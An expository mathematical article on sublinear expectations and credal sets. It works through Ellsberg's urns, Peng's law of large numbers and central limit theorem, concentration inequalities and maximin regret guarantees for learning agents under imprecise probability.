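# Learning guarantees for agents that reason with sublinear expectations

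## Sublinear expectations, credal sets and what a learning guarantee promises

A sublinear expectation assigns an uncertain quantity its highest average over a set of probability distributions, whereas ordinary probability theory uses the average under a single distribution. Probabilists have proved limit theorems for such expectations. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning theorists use the same mathematics, often under other names, to describe agents that cannot assign one definite probability to what they face. A learning guarantee for such an agent is a theorem about what happens as observations accumulate, for instance that its estimates converge or that its reward per round comes close to some benchmark.

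The usual illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Two urns hold 100 balls each, every ball red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the bettor knows nothing about the mix in the other. A ball is drawn from each urn, and a correct bet on its colour pays 100 dollars. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from the observation that people do not care which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the known urn. No single probability of red in the unknown urn fits these choices. If that probability is q, a bet on red is worth 100q and a bet on black 100(1 − q). Either bet on the known urn is worth 50, so preferring that urn would require both values to be below 50, which is impossible because they add up to 100.

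Now suppose the bettor allows for every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet on red then has an expected payoff between 40 and 60 dollars. A bet on black has the same range, because the probability of black also lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Either bet on the known urn has an expected payoff of 50 dollars. A bettor who ranks bets by their worst-case expected payoff therefore prefers the known urn and is indifferent between the colours, as people do.

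The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is an input that Ellsberg's description does not supply. A bettor who allowed for every probability from 0 to 1 would value the bet at zero. Where the range comes from, and whether data can supply it, is a separate problem.

Tossing a fair coin to pick the colour is worth more to this bettor than either bet alone. As long as the mix in the urn cannot depend on how the coin falls, the coin picks the right colour half the time whatever the mix, so the worst case rises from 40 to 50. Randomizing can therefore beat the best fixed choice for an agent with a set of distributions, though it never does for an agent with a single prior. Kosoy (2024) also points out this difference in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*.

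### The upper expectation and the set behind it

Write C for the set of distributions and Eₚ(X) for the ordinary expected value of X under a distribution p. The upper expectation U and the lower expectation L are

U(X) = max of Eₚ(X) over all p in C

L(X) = min of Eₚ(X) over all p in C = −U(−X).

For the bet on red, U is 60 and L is 40. If X is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, U(X) is the event's upper probability, which is 0.6 for red.

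"Sublinear expectation" is the probabilists' name for U. Peng (2010), in *Nonlinear Expectations and Stochastic Calculus under Uncertainty*, defines it without mentioning any set of distributions, as a rule that assigns a number to each random variable and satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if X is at least Y in every outcome, then U(X) ≥ U(Y).
- Constant preservation: U(c) = c for every constant c.
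- Sub-additivity: U(X + Y) ≤ U(X) + U(Y).
- Positive homogeneity: U(λX) = λU(X) for every λ ≥ 0.

Sublinear expectation differs from ordinary expectation in being sub-additive rather than additive. In the urn example, a bet on red and a bet on black each have an upper expectation of 60, which sums to 120, but the two bets together pay exactly 100. No single distribution gives both bets an expectation of 60, because the best distribution for one is the worst for the other. The inequality reverses for lower expectations, which are 40 for each bet and sum to 80, less than 100.

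Any set of distributions gives a U that satisfies the axioms. Conversely, Peng's representation theorem states that every U satisfying them is the maximum over some family of ordinary expectations. This family can be taken to be all linear functionals that never exceed U. For a given X, the rule that sends each multiple aX to a·U(X) is linear and never exceeds U on those multiples, so the Hahn–Banach theorem extends it to all random variables without breaking the bound. The extension belongs to the family and agrees with U at X, so the maximum over the family at X is U(X). Monotonicity and constant preservation ensure that every member is an expectation. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the members may be additive only over finitely many events at a time, and Peng needs a continuity condition to get proper probability measures.

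Different sets of distributions can produce the same U. Adding a mixture of two distributions to a set that already contains both does not change the maximum or minimum average, because the average under the mixture lies between the averages under the two distributions. Theorists therefore add all mixtures and limits and work with closed convex sets, which Isaac Levi called credal sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. With finitely many outcomes, credal sets and sublinear expectations correspond one to one.

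Upper and lower probabilities of events carry less information than a sublinear expectation. In an example from Peng, a box holds 100 white, black and yellow balls, and we know only that there are as many white balls as black ones, with between 20 and 25 of each. Let X be 1 for white, −1 for black and 0 for yellow. The mean of X is zero under every permitted mix. But if we record only the range of each colour's probability, which is 0.2 to 0.25 for white and for black and 0.5 to 0.6 for yellow, we lose the fact that white and black balls are equal in number. Those ranges also allow 25 white balls, 20 black and 55 yellow, which gives X a mean of 0.05. This is one reason Peng builds the theory on expectations rather than on probabilities of events.

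### Why reward calls for the lower expectation

Peng's applications mostly concern losses. If X is a loss, high values are bad, so the upper expectation U(X) is the cautious estimate. An agent that collects rewards should use the lower expectation L(X) if it wants a cautious estimate. The two conventions agree because the upper expectation of the loss −X is minus the lower expectation of the reward X. An agent that maximized the upper expectation of its reward would value the bet on the unknown urn at 60 and prefer it to the known urn, with no assurance of getting anything close to 60. The agent's expected reward is, however, at least L(X) whichever distribution in the set is the actual one.

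This pair of functionals appears in several fields. Peter Huber used the name "upper expectation" in robust statistics in 1981. In the theory of imprecise probabilities, which Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, the same object is called the "upper prevision". De Cooman's *Imprecise probabilities* describes an agent's lower prevision of a gamble as the highest price at which it will buy the gamble, and its upper prevision as the lowest price at which it will sell. The bettor above would buy the bet on red for up to 40 dollars, sell it for 60 or more, and do neither at prices in between. In finance, Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced coherent risk measures in 1999. The risk of a position X is U(−X), the least cash that must be added to make the position acceptable.

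In economics the rule is called maxmin expected utility, and Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from axioms about preference. The two main axioms are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when it mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure thing. Uncertainty aversion requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, as with the coin toss. An agent satisfies these axioms, together with some standard conditions, exactly when it ranks options by their minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of priors. That set is unique unless the agent is indifferent among all options.

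The theorem describes an agent's preferences at one moment. It does not involve data, and it gives no reason to think the agent's credal set is a good one. One could also argue that people who avoid the unknown urn are making a mistake. The learning results do not depend on whether they are, because they use credal sets instead to describe an environment too complicated for a single distribution.

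### Same set, new choice: Peng's independence

Classical limit theorems are about independent draws from one distribution. Peng needed substitutes for both halves of that phrase.

Two random variables X and Y are identically distributed in Peng's sense when U(φ(X)) = U(φ(Y)) for every test function φ in a broad class. In terms of credal sets, X and Y have the same set of possible distributions, but their actual distributions may differ. For example, if two urns of the same size may each contain 40 to 60 red balls, a draw from one and a draw from the other are identically distributed even if one urn holds 41 red balls and the other 58.

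For independence, take a function φ(X, Y) of two variables. Y is independent from X when

U(φ(X, Y)) = U(g(X)), where g(x) = U(φ(x, Y)).

One first fixes the value x and takes the highest expectation over the distributions of Y, and then takes the highest expectation of the result over the distributions of X. Because the inner maximum is taken separately for each x, the distribution of Y that attains it may depend on x, although the credal set for Y is the same for every x. This means that nature observes X and then picks any distribution for Y from that set. "Nature" is the customary name for whatever determines the distribution. It need not be an opponent, and Kosoy describes it as only a mathematical representation of caution about the unquantifiable part of the uncertainty.

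The order of the variables matters, unlike in classical probability. The box of coloured balls gives a numerical version of Peng's general example, using the upper expectation of X·Y², where X is drawn from one such box and Y from another. Y² is 1 unless the second ball is yellow, so its mean lies between 0.4 and 0.5.

Suppose X comes first. After a white ball the payoff is Y², and nature can raise its mean to 0.5 by putting 25 white and 25 black balls in the second box. After a black ball the payoff is −Y², and nature can limit the expected loss to 0.4 by using 20 of each. White and black have the same probability in the first box, at most 0.25, so the upper expectation is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.025. Now suppose Y comes first. Whatever its value, every distribution nature can then choose for X has mean zero, so the upper expectation is 0.

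Other notions of independence for sets of distributions give nature less freedom. Gilboa and Schmeidler form the product of two sets by multiplying each distribution in one by each distribution in the other, and then adding all mixtures of these products. The mixtures are needed to make the result a credal set. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, averages two such products and gets a joint distribution in which one cell has probability 0.2, although the marginal probabilities multiply to 0.1875. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's product, X·Y² has an upper expectation of 0 in either order, since nature must choose a distribution for Y without seeing X. The 0.025 is therefore what nature gains, in this small case, by choosing Y's distribution after seeing X.

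That ability makes Peng's notion the relevant one for learning. A sequence is independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense when each new variable has the same credal set as the first and is independent from all the earlier ones together. The probability of red may then be 0.4 on odd days and 0.6 on even days, or may drop whenever red has just come up. An agent that acts in a world with other agents should expect such changes. The definition does rule out past observations enlarging or shrinking the credal set.

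### Hypotheses, maximin value and regret

So far the agent has only observed outcomes. When it also acts, a robust hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(a) of distributions over outcomes to each action a. The agent has a class of such hypotheses and does not know which to trust. In each round, it chooses an action a, nature picks a distribution from the credal set for that action, and the agent sees an outcome o drawn from that distribution and receives a reward r(a, o), where r is a function it knows. Nature's choice may depend on the whole history and on the action just taken.

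*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a hypothesis H true if, for every action a and every possible history, H(a) contains the distribution that the environment uses for a after that history. Several hypotheses can be true at once. The hypothesis that allows every distribution for every action is always true, but it is almost never useful.

The worst-case value of an action under H, and the maximin value of H, are

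v(H, a) = min of Eₚ(r(a, o)) over all p in H(a)

V(H) = max of v(H, a) over all actions a.

V(H) is the most that an agent could secure per round if someone told it H and nothing more. The maximin regret after T rounds, relative to a true hypothesis H, is

R(T) = T · V(H) − expected total reward over the T rounds.

A guarantee bounds R(T) for every hypothesis in the class and every environment in which that hypothesis is true. If the bound grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per round tends to zero as T grows. For example, if the bound is proportional to √T, multiplying the number of rounds by 100 cuts the bound on the shortfall per round to a tenth.

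In the unknown urn example, suppose the agent chooses each round between betting on red and taking a sure 45 dollars. Under a hypothesis H₁, the probability of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The bet's worst-case expected payoff is then 40 dollars, so V(H₁) is 45. Under H₂, the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and V(H₂) is 50. If the urn in fact gives red with probability 0.55 every time, both hypotheses are true. An agent that always takes the 45 dollars has no regret relative to H₁ but loses 5 dollars a round relative to H₂. One that always bets on red earns 55 dollars a round on average and has negative regret relative to both. An algorithm with a guarantee for the whole class must therefore eventually earn about 50 dollars a round or more, because the true hypothesis with the highest maximin value sets the standard. Appel and Kosoy stress that an agent built for the worst case therefore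 still benefits when conditions are better, to the extent that some hypothesis in its class captures the improvement. If the probability of red dropped to 0.42 on some days, H₂ would be false and the standard would fall to 45.

The standard is also lower than one might like. An agent that knew the probability was 0.55 would earn 55 dollars per round, but an algorithm that earns only 50 still incurs no maximin regret.

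### Realizable, agnostic and partial description

Most guarantees in learning theory rest on one of two assumptions, and credal sets are an attempt at a third.

In the realizable case, the agent's hypothesis class contains an exact description of the environment, with one distribution for each action. Such a description is a robust hypothesis whose credal sets each have a single member, so maximin regret reduces to ordinary regret. Appel and Kosoy consider realizability unrealistic for any agent in the physical world, because an exact description of the world would be far too large and too hard to compute for the agent to handle.

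The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it. If it does, and both players use such a strategy, each is wrong about the other. Researchers have made some progress on this problem but have not found a general and natural class that avoids it.

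An agnostic guarantee makes no assumptions about the environment and compares the agent with the best policy in a given class, judged in hindsight. This works well when there are few actions. In an adversarial bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly and sees only the reward of the action it took, and the rewards may change arbitrarily. Algorithms for these problems achieve regret of order √(KT) for K actions over T rounds, so Kosoy leaves small sets of actions to them. The agnostic standard tends to become too demanding when there are very many actions or when consequences stretch over time. Kosoy and Pathak point to impossibility results for infinite classes of policies. They also point to problems in supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) that are computationally easy in the realizable case and intractable in the agnostic one. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of decision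 problems with states in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

Partial description still assumes that some hypothesis is true, but the hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. In Kosoy's example, a city sets its traffic lights once a day, and residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant but unknown. The split between the two roads depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights, in ways nobody can model. Each hypothesis specifies the expected total and allows every possible split. A model with one distribution per setting would be wrong, since the split changes from day to day. The usual agnostic methods also fail, because there are infinitely many settings and traffic may change abruptly when a light passes some threshold, so the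 result of one setting gives no information about nearby settings. The credal set, however, depends on its parameters in a regular way, and the agent can learn the expected total.

The drawback is a weaker benchmark. Partial description is also still a form of realizability, applied to sets rather than distributions, because at least one hypothesis in the class must be true. If none is, the guarantee as stated does not apply, and no choice of class excludes that possibility for certain.

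### Settling in a set, learning the set, earning the value

"The agent learns" can mean quite different things in this setting, and a theorem that proves one of them may not cover the others.

Suppose someone refills the unknown urn every morning with between 40 and 60 red balls, and an observer who knows those limits records one draw a day. Peng's law of large numbers implies that the long-run share of red lies between 0.4 and 0.6, though it need not approach any particular number. In *Limit theorems with rate of convergence under sublinear expectations*, Fang, Peng and colleagues (2017) bound how far outside that interval the share can be after a given number of draws. The observer learns nothing about the interval itself, because it is a premise of the theorem.

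Recovering unknown limits from the record is harder, because the ends of a credal set affect the data only if the true probabilities actually reach them. If the urn happens to contain exactly 50 red balls every morning, the record looks the same whether the permitted range is 40 to 60 or just 50, however much data the observer collects.

An agent that bets wants its average reward to approach or exceed the maximin value of a true hypothesis. It can achieve this without learning the exact credal set, because distributions that nature never uses cannot lower its reward. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm relies on this fact and learns only the directions in which outcomes have varied. Unlike the observers, however, a bettor sees draws that depend on its own actions, so if it rejects an action too early, it gets no evidence that would correct the mistake.

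## Averaging observations: laws of large numbers and concentration bounds

If a coin's chance of heads can change from flip to flip but always stays between 0.4 and 0.6, Peng's law of large numbers describes where the share of heads can end up in the long run. Later results bound how far the share can fall outside that range after a given number of flips.

### Peng's law and the maximal distribution

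Suppose X₁, X₂, … are independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense. Write Mₙ for the average of the first n of them, and let a = L(X₁) and b = U(X₁) be the lowest and highest possible means. For every continuous test function φ that grows no faster than linearly, Peng proves that

U(φ(Mₙ)) → max of φ(y) over a ≤ y ≤ b, as n → ∞.

Putting −φ in place of φ shows that the lower expectation of φ(Mₙ) tends to the minimum of φ over the same interval.

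The function φ can represent a payoff that depends on the average. For example, a contract on the coin might pay 100 dollars times the distance between the share of heads and one half. After many flips, the contract's upper expectation is close to 10 dollars, because the share may settle at 0.4 or 0.6. Its lower expectation is close to zero, because the share may also settle at 0.5.

The limit in this law is the maximal distribution. A random variable η has the maximal distribution on [a, b] if U(φ(η)) equals the maximum of φ over [a, b] for every test function φ. Its credal set contains every distribution on the interval, including those that put all their weight on one point, so we know only that η lies in the interval. For example, the uniform distribution on [0.4, 0.6] gives a value between 0.4 and 0.45 probability 0.25, whereas the maximal distribution on the same interval gives that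 event upper probability 1 and lower probability 0.

In Peng's theory, maximal distributions correspond to the constants of classical probability, and they reduce to constants when a = b. If η′ is an independent copy of η, then η + η′ has the same distribution as 2η, so averaging the two does not reduce the uncertainty, whereas averaging a normal variable with an independent copy of itself does reduce the spread.

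The easier half of the law's proof shows that the upper expectation of φ(Mₙ) is, in the limit, at least the maximum of φ over the interval. Suppose φ reaches that maximum at y. If every observation is drawn independently from the same allowed distribution with mean y, then φ(Mₙ) converges to φ(y) by the ordinary law of large numbers. The harder half shows that no strategy for choosing the distributions takes the average far outside the interval.

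Peng's proof uses a differential equation. If u(t, x) is the upper expectation of φ(x + tη), then u solves ∂u/∂t = g(∂u/∂x), where g(p) is the maximum of p·y over the interval, and u(1, 0) is the limit in the law. Later proofs avoid differential equations. In *On the necessary and sufficient conditions for Peng's law of large numbers*, Li and Zong (2021) use only truncation and Chebyshev's inequality, and also determine exactly when the law holds.

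When the mean has no uncertainty, the proof is short. Peng (2006), in *Law of Large Numbers and Central Limit Theorem under Nonlinear Expectations*, treated this case first, with a = b = 0. In the expanded square of X₁ + … + Xₙ, the cross terms XᵢXⱼ have upper and lower expectation zero, so they drop out and U(Mₙ²) is at most U(X₁²)/n, as in the classical theory. When a < b, the cross terms no longer vanish, because the means of several observations can shift in the same direction.

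### How far outside the interval

Let d(Mₙ) be the distance from the average to the interval [a, b], which is zero when the average lies inside. Fang and colleagues prove that

U(d(Mₙ)²) ≤ 2[σ² + (b − a)²]/n,

where σ² is the largest variance that X₁ has under any distribution in its credal set. They also show that no smaller interval would do. If one cuts a piece off [a, b], nature can keep the average in that piece, and the expected distance does not tend to zero.

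For the coin, the variance p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so σ² = 0.25, and the squared width of the interval is 0.04. After 10,000 flips, the expected squared distance is at most 2 × 0.29/10,000 = 0.000058. The upper probability that the share of heads lies more than 0.02 outside the interval is therefore at most 0.000058/0.02² = 0.145.

An observation may also have several components, such as the counts of different colours in a handful of balls. The possible means then form a convex set instead of an interval. If this set is a polytope with m corners, Fang and colleagues bound the expected squared distance by m times [σ² + (diameter)²]/n. An interval has two corners, which explains the factor 2. A disc is not a polytope, and for it they obtain only a bound of order n^(−2/5) on the expected distance, compared with n^(−1/2) for a polytope. The exponent 2/5 comes from enclosing the disc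 in a polygon with m corners. As m increases, the gap between polygon and disc shrinks like 1/m², while the bound for the polygon grows like √(m/n). The two balance when m is about n^(1/5).

It would be odd if a disc were really harder than a polygon, and later work shows that it is not.

### One distribution at a time

The better proofs fix one strategy for nature, which is a rule that gives the chance of heads on the next flip after every possible history, and then use ordinary probability theory. With the strategy fixed, the flips follow a distribution P over sequences. A bound that holds for every such P also holds for the upper probability.

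Let pᵢ be the mean of Xᵢ under P, given the earlier observations. *A note on the convergence rate of Peng's law of large numbers* (Hu, Li and Li, 2021) uses the fact that pᵢ always lies between a and b. If pᵢ exceeded b after some set of histories with positive probability, a bet that pays Xᵢ − b after those histories, and nothing otherwise, would have a positive expected value under P. But Peng's independence gives this bet an upper expectation of at most zero, because the credal set for Xᵢ is the same after every history.

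Now subtract the conditional means. With Dᵢ = Xᵢ − pᵢ,

Mₙ = (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n + (D₁ + … + Dₙ)/n.

The first term is an average of numbers in [a, b], so it also lies in [a, b]. The distance d(Mₙ) is therefore at most the absolute value of the second term. Each Dᵢ has mean zero given the past, so the running sum of the Dᵢ is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. The probabilities may vary in any way between observations, but the resulting changes in the mean appear only in the first term.

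The Dᵢ are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. From this Hu and colleagues get

U(d(Mₙ)²) ≤ σ²/n,

without the factor 2 or the width of the interval. The failure probability for the coin falls from 0.145 to 0.0625. They also bound the error in Peng's law itself. If the slope of φ never exceeds 1, then U(φ(Mₙ)) differs from its limit by at most σ/√n, which is 0.005 for the coin after 10,000 flips. The observations need not be identically distributed for the law to hold at a definite rate, as long as they share the same a and b and their tails are not too heavy.

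*Inequalities for independent random vectors under sublinear expectations* (Li and Hu, 2024) extends the argument to vectors. Vectors have no natural order, so a mean can't lie "between a and b", but it can be compared with the limits in each direction separately. If the conditional mean stays within the limits in every direction, it stays in the convex set. The bound σ²/n then holds for a convex set of any shape, so the slower rate for the disc came from the earlier method of proof.

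When the observations are bounded, the martingale gives much more than a variance. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality for the coin is

P(D₁ + … + Dₙ ≥ nt) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Its proof takes three steps. Given the past, Dᵢ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds the conditional expectation of exp(λDᵢ) by exp(λ²/8) for every λ > 0. Applying this bound one observation at a time shows that the expectation of exp(λ(D₁ + … + Dₙ)) is at most exp(nλ²/8). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability above by exp(nλ²/8 − λnt), which equals exp(−2nt²) when λ = 4t.

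With n = 10,000 and t = 0.02 the exponent is −8, so the share of heads exceeds 0.62 with probability at most 0.00034. The same bound holds for a share below 0.38, so the probability of either is less than 0.0007. These bounds hold for every strategy of nature, so they also bound the upper probability, with no correction needed for the infinite number of strategies.

This bound is still conservative. The share is most likely to exceed 0.62 when Nature sets the chance to 0.6 every time, and the normal approximation then gives a probability of about 0.00002.

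### Exponential inequalities inside the theory

Probabilists had also proved exponential bounds by working directly with the upper expectation. In *Exponential inequalities under the sub-linear expectations*, Zhang (2014) writes that martingale methods and several other classical tools are not valid there, because a sublinear expectation is not additive. This limitation affects U itself but not the argument above, which applies the martingale inequality to each member of the credal set and takes the maximum only at the end.

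Independence can replace the martingale argument. The upper expectation of a product of independent nonnegative variables is the product of their upper expectations, so one can bound U(exp(λ(X₁ + … + Xₙ))) factor by factor and then continue as before. For the coin, this gives the same bound, exp(−2nt²), because exp(λX) has its highest expectation when the chance of heads is 0.6, and Hoeffding's lemma applies in that case.

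Zhang's own inequality is more general. Suppose every Xᵢ has an upper expectation of at most zero, and let Sₙ be their sum and B the sum of the U(Xᵢ²). Then for all x, y > 0 the upper probability that Sₙ ≥ x is at most

(upper probability that some Xᵢ ≥ y) + exp(−[x²/(2(xy + B))]·[1 + ⅔ ln(1 + xy/B)]).

To apply the bound to the coin, let Xᵢ be the result of a flip minus 0.6. Xᵢ never exceeds 0.4, so setting y just above 0.4 removes the first term. A share above 0.62 corresponds to x > 200, so we use x = 200. The upper expectation of Xᵢ² is 0.28, so B = 2,800, and the bound is about 0.00085 for one side and 0.0017 for both.

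That is more than twice the Azuma–Hoeffding figure. The difference comes from B, which measures spread around 0.6 and reaches 0.28 per flip only when nature lowers the chance to 0.4. Lowering the chance makes a share above 0.62 less likely, but it also increases B, which loosens the bound.

In return, Zhang's inequality does not need bounded observations, because the first term accounts for rare large values. A companion result covers lower probabilities. After 10,000 flips, the lower probability that the share of heads exceeds 0.42 is below 0.001, because the probability of heads may be 0.4 on every flip. The upper probability of the same event is practically 1, because the probability of heads may instead be 0.6 on every flip. *On the law of the iterated logarithm under the sub-linear expectations* (2021) gives similar inequalities for the largest of the partial sums S₁, …, Sₙ, which an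 observer needs when checking the total after every flip.

The two lines of work meet in Seyoum (2026), in *Exponential Concentration Inequalities For Independent Random Vectors Under Sublinear Expectations*. Seyoum takes Li and Hu's result that conditional means stay in the set and applies martingale inequalities to what remains. For vectors with d components and length at most M, one version bounds the upper probability of a distance above t by

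2·5^d·exp(−nt²/(32M²)).

The factor 5^d comes from checking a finite set of directions that nearly covers all of them. For the coin, with M = 1, the bound is 8.8, which is no use for a probability. A sharper version uses a martingale inequality for matrices, which handles all directions at once:

(d + 1)·exp(−nt²/(2σ² + 4Mt/3)).

Here the coin gets about 0.001. In ten dimensions the factor in front is 11, where the covering argument gives almost 20 million.

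The Azuma–Hoeffding bound leaves little room for improvement, at least for the coin. Nature may leave the chance at 0.6 forever, so no bound can beat the best one for an ordinary coin with that chance. Large-deviation theory gives that coin an exponent of about 8.4, compared with 8 from Azuma–Hoeffding. Seyoum also gives a general theorem that the rate exp(−cnt²) is optimal, but it covers only margins t up to σ/(4√n), where the exponent in the lower bound is at most 1/8, so it does not reach the margins at which failure is rare. The construction behind the theorem mixes product distributions, so nature cannot react to earlier draws as Peng's independence allows. The lower bound still holds under Peng's independence, because giving nature more strategies can only raise an upper probability.

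### What a single long sequence can do

The bounds so far concern one value of n at a time. A strong law describes the whole infinite sequence of averages. Zhang (2021), in *The sufficient and necessary conditions of the strong law of large numbers*, proves that the averages have a limit point outside [a, b] only with upper probability zero. Within the interval nearly anything can happen:

- For every point c in [a, b], the upper probability that Mₙ converges to c is one.
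- The upper probability is also one that Mₙ never settles and its limit points fill the whole interval.
- At a fixed n, the upper probability that Mₙ lies within a given margin of c tends to one as n grows.

These statements are compatible because each describes something nature can do. To make the share of heads move back and forth across the whole interval, nature can set the chance to 0.6 until the share passes 0.59, then to 0.4 until it drops below 0.41, and so on, with turning points that approach 0.6 and 0.4. The swings get slower and slower, since moving the share from 0.41 to 0.59 takes about 18 times as many flips as came before it.

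The strong law requires the integral over x from 0 to infinity of the upper probability that |X₁| > x to be finite. Bounded observations, such as coin flips, always satisfy this tail condition. For a single distribution, the integral is the expected value of |X₁|. For a credal set, it can be infinite even when every distribution in the set has a modest mean, because the worst distribution may differ from one threshold x to the next.

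An example shows what goes wrong then. For k = 2, 3, 4, …, let the k-th distribution give the value k with probability 1/(k ln k) and the value 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1/ln k, so all the means lie between 0 and 1.45. Peng's law holds for this family, but the integral is infinite. Suppose nature uses the distribution with k = 10n in round n. The probabilities 1/(10n ln(10n)) add up to infinity, so with probability one the value 10n turns up in infinitely many rounds n, although it is very unlikely in any particular late round. Each time it turns up, the average is at least 10.

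Zhang shows that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. An earlier strong law, in *Rosenthal's inequalities for independent and negatively dependent random variables under sub-linear expectations* (2014), had the same integral condition but also assumed that the sublinear expectation is continuous. Zhang later found this assumption very restrictive because it makes a sublinear expectation nearly linear, leaving little of the uncertainty that the theory is about. The 2021 theorem drops the continuity assumption, though its statements about what nature can achieve still need a milder regularity condition.

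Fang and colleagues show that when a < b, there is no random limit η, even one that varies from sequence to sequence, for which U(|Mₙ − η|) tends to zero. They compute the upper expectation of a product involving Mₙ and η in two ways. For the coin, take −(Mₙ − 0.5)(η − 0.5). If η existed, Mₙ would be close to it for large n, so the product would be close to −(η − 0.5)². This is never positive, so the upper expectation could not tend to anything above zero. But η depends only on flips after the n-th, because dropping the first n flips does not change a long-run average. Nature can therefore keep Mₙ near 0.6 and then bring η down to 0.4, which makes the product about 0.01. This contradicts the first calculation, so η cannot exist.

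Fang and colleagues use a different product, and their calculation contains an error. They split the product's upper expectation into two factors, but the product rule in Zhang's 2014 paper applies only if the second factor's upper expectation is nonnegative, and theirs is −1. Done correctly, both of their calculations give zero, so there is no contradiction. Using the centred product instead does give a contradiction, so the conclusion still holds.

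### What an agent gains

Suppose an agent uses the concentration bound to test the hypothesis that the coin's chance of heads always lies in [0.4, 0.6]. If the share of heads after 10,000 flips is above 0.62 or below 0.38, the agent can reject the hypothesis. The upper probability of rejecting it wrongly is below 0.0007, even if the chance of heads on each flip depends on earlier results. The test can't confirm the hypothesis, because a share of 0.5 would fit a narrower interval just as well.

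The exponential rate matters most when there are many hypotheses. Suppose the agent tests 1,000 intervals on the same 10,000 flips and wants the upper probability of any wrong rejection to be at most 0.001. With Azuma–Hoeffding, a single interval needs a margin of about 0.020, and 1,000 intervals need 0.027. With the bound σ²/n on the squared distance, a single interval needs a margin of 0.16, and 1,000 intervals need a margin of 5, which is useless because the share of heads cannot exceed 1.

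These bounds also apply to an agent's reward. An agent that bets on heads every time, for 100 dollars a flip, has a lower expectation of 40 dollars per bet. After 10,000 flips, its average reward is at least 38 dollars per bet with lower probability above 0.9996. So the lower expectation, which values a bet in advance, is also nearly a lower bound on the agent's average reward in the long run.

The same argument covers an agent that changes its bets based on earlier results. If H is a true hypothesis and the agent takes action aᵢ in round i, its expected reward in that round given the history is at least v(H, aᵢ), the worst-case value of that action. If rewards are bounded, there is therefore only a small upper probability that the total reward over n rounds falls more than a few multiples of √n below v(H, a₁) + … + v(H, aₙ).

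Low regret requires more than concentration. Maximin regret compares the total reward with n·V(H), so concentration still leaves the sum of the gaps V(H) − v(H, aᵢ), which depends on the actions the agent picks. An agent that always takes a poor action has a well-concentrated reward, but its regret grows in proportion to n. To choose better, the agent has to learn something about H. The theorems above take H as given.

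## The size of fluctuations: the central limit theorem with uncertain variance

Suppose a gambler bets on a fair coin n times and can set each stake anywhere from 1 to 2 dollars after seeing the earlier results. The expected gain on every toss is zero, so the average gain per toss tends to zero by the law of large numbers. The total gain is typically of order √n dollars, and its distribution depends on how the gambler varies the stakes. Peng's central limit theorem describes what the gambler can achieve at this scale. For an observer who knows only the limits on the stakes, the gambler's choices represent the unknown behavior of nature.

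### Peng's theorem and the G-heat equation

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense, with a certain mean of zero, so that U(X₁) = L(X₁) = 0. The variance may lie anywhere between σ₋² = L(X₁²) and σ₊² = U(X₁²), and U(|X₁|³) is finite. Write Sₙ for the sum of the first n variables. Peng proves that, for every bounded function φ with bounded slope,

U(φ(Sₙ/√n)) → U(φ(ξ)), as n → ∞,

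where ξ has the G-normal distribution with these variance bounds. A variable is G-normal if, for all a, b ≥ 0 and any independent copy ξ′, the sum aξ + bξ′ has the same distribution as √(a² + b²)·ξ. When σ₋ = σ₊ this is the ordinary normal distribution. Otherwise there is no single bell curve to integrate against, and one finds U(φ(ξ)) by solving a differential equation.

Let u(t, x) be the highest expected value of φ that nature can reach from position x when a fraction t of the steps remains. With no steps left, u(0, x) = φ(x). The limit in the theorem is u(1, 0). In between, u satisfies the G-heat equation,

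∂u/∂t = ½σ²·∂²u/∂x², with σ = σ₊ where ∂²u/∂x² ≥ 0 and σ = σ₋ where ∂²u/∂x² < 0.

The left side is the rate at which extra time raises the value, and the right side is nature's gain from moving. A step of σ/√n up or down, with equal chances, changes the expected value of u by about σ²/(2n) times the second derivative of u. This change is positive where u is convex, so nature picks the high variance there, and negative where u is concave, so nature picks the low variance to limit the loss.

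If φ is convex everywhere, u stays convex, nature always uses σ₊, and the limit is an ordinary normal expectation with standard deviation σ₊. If φ is concave, u stays concave and nature always uses σ₋, which becomes the standard deviation in the limit. In the gambler's case, |Sₙ|/√n has an upper expectation near 1.60 and a lower expectation near 0.80. Peng suggests that the result for convex and concave φ explains why traders and risk managers can often use normal distributions for data that do not fit them, provided they choose the variance carefully.

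In one dimension, the proof follows the value function u(1 − i/n, Sᵢ/√n) as i runs from 0 to n. It starts at u(1, 0), the claimed limit, and ends at φ(Sₙ/√n). At each step, the time remaining falls by 1/n, which subtracts about (1/n)·∂u/∂t. The move from Sᵢ to Sᵢ₊₁ adds a term proportional to Xᵢ₊₁ and a term in Xᵢ₊₁². The first has upper and lower expectation zero because the mean is certain. The second has upper expectation (1/n)·∂u/∂t by the G-heat equation, which cancels the change due to time and leaves only the error of the Taylor expansion. *Multi-dimensional central limit theorems and laws of large numbers under sublinear expectations* (Hu and Zhou, 2012) carries out the proof for vectors, with a set of covariance matrices in place of the variance interval.

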